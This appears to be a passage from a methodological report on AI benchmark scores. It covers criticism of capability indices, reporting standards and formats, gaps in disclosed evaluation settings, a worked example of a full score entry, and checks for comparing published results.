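Critics of capability indices focus on the distances between scores. In an informal essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmark scores can rank models loosely but can't measure how much better one is, because the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems, it may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 problems share. Lizka also doubts that combining benchmarks solves this, because benchmarks tend to share biases. Twenty benchmarks showing the same trend may be equivalent to only about three independent observations.

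*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) applies the argument to the ECI's formula. The index treats the step from 50% to 73% as equal to the step from 88% to 95%, because each is one unit on the assumed curve at slope 1. A curve based on the normal distribution looks almost the same, but it makes the second step about a fifth smaller than the first. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would barely change the broad picture. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

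This matters because developers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the latest AI models. Suppose progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability. AI models would still rise from low to high scores on each one at the usual pace. The statistical model can distinguish this slowdown from steady progress only if its assumption about the curves is correct.

Claims about changes in the speed of progress are less secure than claims about its direction. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not as proof.

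### What an index can support

Epoch AI concedes part of this criticism in its guidance. It says that an ECI value is meaningless by itself and that the index isn't linearly related to benchmark accuracy. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. But it maintains that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which is the claim Lewis disputes.

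The strongest defence of the index, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that linking benchmarks lets researchers follow models over a longer period, because individual benchmarks soon become too easy to show progress. The results also agree with some outside evidence. Ho and colleagues found that ECI capabilities explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. An index can show that models have improved a great deal, or that one is clearly ahead of another, but it doesn't make raw scores from different benchmarks comparable.

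For a particular use, a narrower index may be more helpful. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general value of 160. Readers can't use these versions to tell whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

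Anyone who quotes an index value should include its interval and the date, since a model's value can change when Epoch AI adds results for other models. Quoting the value directly is also better than converting it into an expected score on a benchmark the model was never tested on. As the link between GSO and SWE-fficiency showed, such a prediction can be about 15 points off even when it ranks the models correctly.

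## Write the report, or check someone else's

A benchmark score needs more detail than an index value, because readers may want to recalculate it, rerun the test or compare it with another score. Several organisations have published guidance on what to include, nearly all of it voluntary.

### What the standards ask for

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released it for voluntary use as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft in July, when it published its own best practice document. Another draft, on how much AI adds to what people can do, is open for comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best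 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

DCOD's French-language summary, *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), describes NIST AI 800-2 as recommending that evaluators record the temperature and reasoning effort and give agents a fixed budget, for example 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output. The draft is voluntary, despite the word "impose" in the title.

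In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) makes a broader set of proposals. It also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

Researchers have built two shared formats for benchmark results. *Every Eval Ever* is a file format and public database led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards*, from the EvalEval Coalition, a research community, combine those results with information about the benchmark and the model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues derived the cards' fields from 52 papers on evaluation practice (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). Both formats accept incomplete records, and the cards give no grades. EvalEval's technical guide to the cards, *How the four signals are computed*, lists eight settings that someone may need to rerun an evaluation.

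The main requests on the four topics are:

| Topic | What to report or do | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Give the formula or code behind the score, and describe the dataset | ISED |
| Uncertainty | Include a confidence interval in almost all evaluations | ISED |
| Settings | Record up to eight items, such as output length, harness version and number of attempts | EvalEval |
| Judge | Give its version and prompt, and say how far people checked its verdicts | ISED |
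| Judge, when comparing systems | Use the same criteria and grader for all of them, and check the grader against human judgements | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

Neither ISED's proposals nor EvalEval's eight settings mention empty or unreadable answers. Yet changing only how those answers were handled moved Gemma-4's score on one CTI-Bench task from 0.2% to 100%. Publishing the scoring code would reveal the rule, but only to readers who study it. Reuel and colleagues also list STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological evaluations, which they rate as a partial reporting framework without a format for run data. NIST covers statistical models of uncertainty in a separate report, AI 800-3.

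The EU's AI Act, which is binding, and China's national standard GB/T 45654 both call for documented evidence of what the evaluator measured and how, but neither prescribes a particular academic benchmark (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026, *Auditing the Audit*). A developer could therefore be legally required to document its evaluations but not to use any of the formats above.

### How much published results leave out

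Reuel and colleagues applied their format to 101,955 public results for 5,816 models. They sorted these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric, and checked whether each had the minimum information needed to rerun the evaluation. This was the temperature and the maximum output length, plus, for agent benchmarks, the harness and the run's plan and limits.

| Missing information | Share of combinations |
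|---|---|
| At least one required field | 96.5% |
| Maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits of the run (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers had filled in 0.0%.

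The Every Eval Ever team found similar gaps. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers named the platform serving the model only 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time. Reuel and colleagues' figures imply about 6% for temperature. IBM Research doesn't state its denominator, so it's unclear whether the two temperature figures conflict.

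These rates may overstate how often developers keep settings secret. Much of the data comes from leaderboards, which may omit a setting that the developer published in a paper. Each result also counts separately, so one large leaderboard that omits the temperature can raise the rates a lot. EvalEval's current check uses the list of eight settings instead of the shorter one behind the 96.5%, so comparing a newer figure from its website with 96.5% wouldn't show whether reporting had improved.

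Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that most give a single estimate without an interval. They also criticise developers for calling the share of harmful answers in a test the "probability" of harm, because the test prompts aren't a random sample of what users ask. They recommend terms such as "observed frequency".

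### The 5% test for conflicting scores

Evaluation Cards flag a result when published scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range:

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest possible score}-\text{lowest possible score}}>0.05$$

EvalEval flags a gap between scores when it exceeds 5% of the scale's range. That is more than 5 points for a percentage, or more than 0.2 for a rating from 1 to 5, where the range is 4. EvalEval applies the test once to results from the same party under different settings and once to results from different parties. The card then lists the settings that differ.

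Few scores can be checked with the second version of the test, because only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Of the pairs with results from more than one party, 7.2% had a gap above the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also compared results for the same metric from different organisations, and 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) had a gap above the threshold. Quoting the 51.9% without saying that it covers only those 181 groups would wrongly suggest that evaluators disagree about half of all published scores.

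The test is useful for deciding when to look for a cause, but it uses the same threshold for every metric and does not account for sampling error. Two runs of the system in the constructed example on the same 400 tasks would differ by more than 5 points less than 1% of the time. On 30 tasks with the same variation between runs, they would differ by that much about 40% of the time. On a large benchmark, a gap of 3 points may be far beyond chance, but the test would not flag it. It also would not flag the difference between harm rates of 1% and 4%, although one is four times the other.

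The test can also miss a change in definition. In the constructed example, dropping the 20 empty runs raises the score from 57.0% to 60.0% without triggering the flag. Doubling the token budget does trigger it, because the score rises to 63.0%.

### A full entry for the constructed example

The example entry below contains what a reader needs to check the score. Its system details, payment and choice of reference setting are invented.

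| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often the system solves coding tasks like these at the first attempt |
| System | Version 1, in harness version 2.3, on the developer's own servers |
| Event | The code passes all of the task's tests after one attempt |
| Counts | 400 attempted: 228 passed, 152 failed at least one test, 20 returned nothing gradable |
| Exclusions | None; the 20 empty runs count as failures (without them, 228/380 = 60.0%) |
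| Score | 57.0%; the 95% interval of 50% to 64% covers similar tasks from other repositories, at the reference setting |
| Categories | Bug fixes 168/240, new features 48/120, database changes 12/40 |
| Settings tested | Reference 57.0%, repeat 57.5%, reworded prompt 56.0%, double token budget 63.0%, high effort 53.0%, high effort with double budget 72.0% |
| Choice of reference | The evaluator fixed the reference setting before the first run |
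| Grader | Software tests, no judge; nobody has measured how often the tests reject correct code or accept faulty code |
| Supported comparison | Version 2, with the same tasks, harness and settings: 240 passes, 36 tasks gained, 24 lost, a difference of 3.0 points (−0.8 to +6.8 if tasks are independent) |
| Unsupported comparisons | Scores from other benchmarks, other harnesses or larger token budgets, and scores that count the best of several attempts |
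| Interests | The developer paid for the runs but did not choose the tasks |

A report that gives only "57%" could mean 228 of 400 tasks or 4 of 7. For 4 of 7, the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 84%. Such a report also leaves out that the same system scored 72.0% under another reasonable setting, and that it passed 70% of the bug fixes but only 30% of the database changes.

The repeat also gives information about reliability. In a comment on NIST AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers argue that accuracy isn't enough and that evaluators should measure reliability too. Here the score hardly changed, but 50 of the 400 results did, so a user who tries the same task twice will fairly often get a different outcome.

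If a judge had graded the runs, the entry would also need to describe the judge and give the counts of human labels used in any correction. With the error rates from the earlier example, the score would be reported as "49.3% after correction (40% to 58%); the judge passed 57.0%".

If a table or press release has room for only one sentence, it could read, "The system solved 228 of 400 coding tasks at the first attempt (57.0%; 95% interval 50% to 64% for similar tasks), with 20 empty runs counted as failures." The sentence should link to the full entry.

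### When repeated runs cost too much

The six settings in the entry took 2,400 runs. At $10 per run, that would cost $24,000, and long agent tasks can cost much more. Small evaluators may object that they can't afford this.

They can still publish most of the entry. The counts, the exclusions and the interval of 50% to 64% need only the first 400 runs, which cost $4,000. The rest of the entry needs the repeats and the extra settings, which they can run on a random sample of 100 tasks. The repeat adds 100 runs and the four other settings add 400, for a total of 900 runs, or $9,000.

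A sample of 100 tasks is large enough for the repeat. If 12 of the 100 results change, the share that changes is between about 7% and 20%, which gives a standard error of 0.9 to 1.6 points for a score on these exact 400 tasks. That range is narrow enough for most purposes. The sample is less suitable for comparing settings. If two settings give different results on 15% of tasks, a test on 100 tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more. It would probably detect the 15-point gain from high effort with a double budget but miss the 6-point gain from the budget alone. The evaluator should therefore say in the entry that they tested the settings on 100 tasks, and shouldn't treat a small difference as proof that a setting has no effect.

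Reusing published results can save more. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the results collected in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. But old results can replace new ones only if their settings match, and few records contain enough information to check that. An evaluator can also save by stopping early once the evidence is clear, using a rule fixed in advance. An ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if the evaluator kept checking the results and stopped when they looked good.

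The International Network considers it an open research question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Until there is an agreed answer, evaluators should state what they left out to save money.

### What to keep private

Publishing every question and output would make a score easier to check, but it can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on the published items, deliberately or not. In chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, the items may also contain instructions for causing harm. A judge prompt can likewise contain the correct answer to a dangerous question.

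Neither problem usually justifies omitting the counts, the interval or the token budget. For the sensitive parts, ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers who need to fix a weakness. An evaluator can withhold a dangerous dataset but publish how experts created and validated it, along with harmless examples written for the purpose.

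To protect a benchmark from contamination, ISED proposes keeping some items private and comparing scores on the public and private items. This comparison needs many private items. Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example publishes 300 tasks and keeps another 100, chosen at random, private. If the tasks are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 11 points, so training on the public tasks could inflate the public score by several points without anyone noticing. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items would reduce the risk substantially.

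A third party can also run the tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme from July 2026 in which organisations submit datasets or models, and NIST tests the models on data that their developers can't see. All the models get the same data, metrics and scoring. Outsiders still have to trust the host on the quality of the questions. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues confirmed 238 wrong reference answers, which they could find only because they had the items. A host should therefore let a few independent experts inspect a private dataset and publish how many errors they found.

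### Checking a published score

The order of the checks matters because a failure at one step can make the later ones pointless. For example, an interval around a score doesn't help if the grader couldn't parse the answers.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| 1. Who ran the test, and where did they first publish the result? | Only the developer has reported it, or the figure comes from a news article |
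| 2. What counts as success, and after how many attempts? | The report says "solved" without a rule, or "up to" before the number |
| 3. Which cases are in the denominator? | There are no counts, or the percentage doesn't fit the stated number of items |
| 4. What does the interval cover? | There is none, or it reflects only reruns of the same items |
| 5. Which settings did the system have? | One system had a special harness, more tokens or more attempts |
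| 6. Who or what graded the answers? | The report doesn't name the judge, or gives one accuracy figure for all systems |
| 7. Does the comparison match? | The two scores come from different benchmark versions or different tables |

The third check uses arithmetic to look for missing cases. With 400 tasks and one run each, a score can only be a multiple of 0.25%, so 57.1% is impossible. LoopsBench, the benchmark of long programming tasks, has 112 of them. The 24.11% for Claude's dynamic workflows is 27/112, but no whole number of tasks out of 112 gives the other three published rates of 17.65%, 7.84% and 20.59%. All three fit a denominator of 102, as 18, 8 and 21 solved tasks. If each method attempted each task once, ten tasks are probably missing from three of the four rows. There may be a good reason, but a reader should find it before comparing the rows.

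At the last step, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference if both systems took the same test. ISED sensibly cautions that when two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly and their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer one. But suppose a third version of the system in the constructed example passes 253 of the 400 tasks, with 40 gains and 15 losses compared with the first. Treating tasks as independent, the two versions' separate intervals are 52% to 62% and 59% to 68%, which overlap. The paired difference is 6.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 9.8, so the improvement is clear.

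A short news report may have enough detail for some of these checks but not others. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI tested about 30 models on 600 private questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. If each model answered every question once and the questions are independent, the best score's margin of error is about 4 points, so its lead over a typical model is much larger than sampling error. The article omits how Scale AI graded the answers and treated refusals. Readers would need that information from the company before concluding that the leading models know more chemistry, because those models might just refuse less often.

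The answer is "not comparable" if the two scores use different events, weights, denominators or operating regimes and the published data don't allow a recalculation. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from different harnesses aren't comparable, but readers can still compare the two systems by their scores in the Standard harness. If the conditions match but the interval for the difference includes zero, the answer is "no clear difference". If the report omits the conditions, the answer is "not enough information", and the evaluator may be able to supply them.

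### When the check itself is wrong

Li and colleagues studied a common way to check whether a benchmark is valid. The auditor edits the items and watches the score. Changes in format or wording should make little difference, while a change that reverses the right answer should have a large effect. They compared the two with a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{average change after edits to the meaning being tested}}{\text{largest average change after edits to format or wording}}$$

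If the denominator is below 0.01, they use 0.01 instead. A high ratio suggests that the model responds to the meaning being tested and not to superficial features. They tried this with two small open models on five safety benchmarks, using 200 items from each, and recorded every fault in their own audit. Several faults had produced believable results:

- One type of format edit never reached the model. On two benchmarks, every prompt was identical before and after the edit, so the model would have looked perfectly robust to it.
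- A rule for finding answers could read only 44% of one model's outputs and counted the rest as wrong. Some format edits changed how many answers it could read, which looked like a change in the model's behaviour.
- One model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes. This looked like excellent fairness, but the software had marked the stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer.

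Repairing the first fault introduced another. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic statements, the repaired grader looked for "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. On most items neither was there, so the grader always chose the more common label. Edits to format and wording therefore had no effect on the score, and edits to meaning changed it by 0.2 only because they changed the correct label. The formula gives a ratio of 0.2/0.01 = 20, which looks excellent even though the grader's choices didn't depend on the model's output. Li and colleagues found the fault only by looking at the probabilities for each item.

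Other results have two possible explanations that no repair can separate. BBQ tests whether a model's answers depend on people's demographic group, so a fair model shouldn't change its answers when the group changes. Qwen didn't change its answers, but it scored only 34% on questions with three options, about what guessing would give, so it may have been either fair or guessing. An auditor has to state in advance how each edit should affect the score, and check that the original score is clearly above chance.

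Li and colleagues turned these lessons into six checks. Besides those two requirements, an auditor should confirm that the edits reach the grader and that the grader can read at least 95% of the answers. The effect of format and wording edits must be large enough for the ratio to be meaningful, and the interval must keep each original item paired with its edited versions. Every repair needs a test that would fail if the old fault came back. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks, because Li and colleagues hadn't fully implemented two of them, so these failures don't show whether the five benchmarks are valid. The study is also a single case with two models, so it can't show how common such faults are in other audits.

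Their main recommendation is to publish a history of the faults with the final figures. Each entry should include the wrong number, how someone discovered the fault, whether an earlier repair had caused it, and how much the fix changed the result. Such a record would also be useful for an ordinary benchmark score. If an evaluator corrected a token limit that had cut off answers, for example, readers could look for the same fault in other results from that harness.
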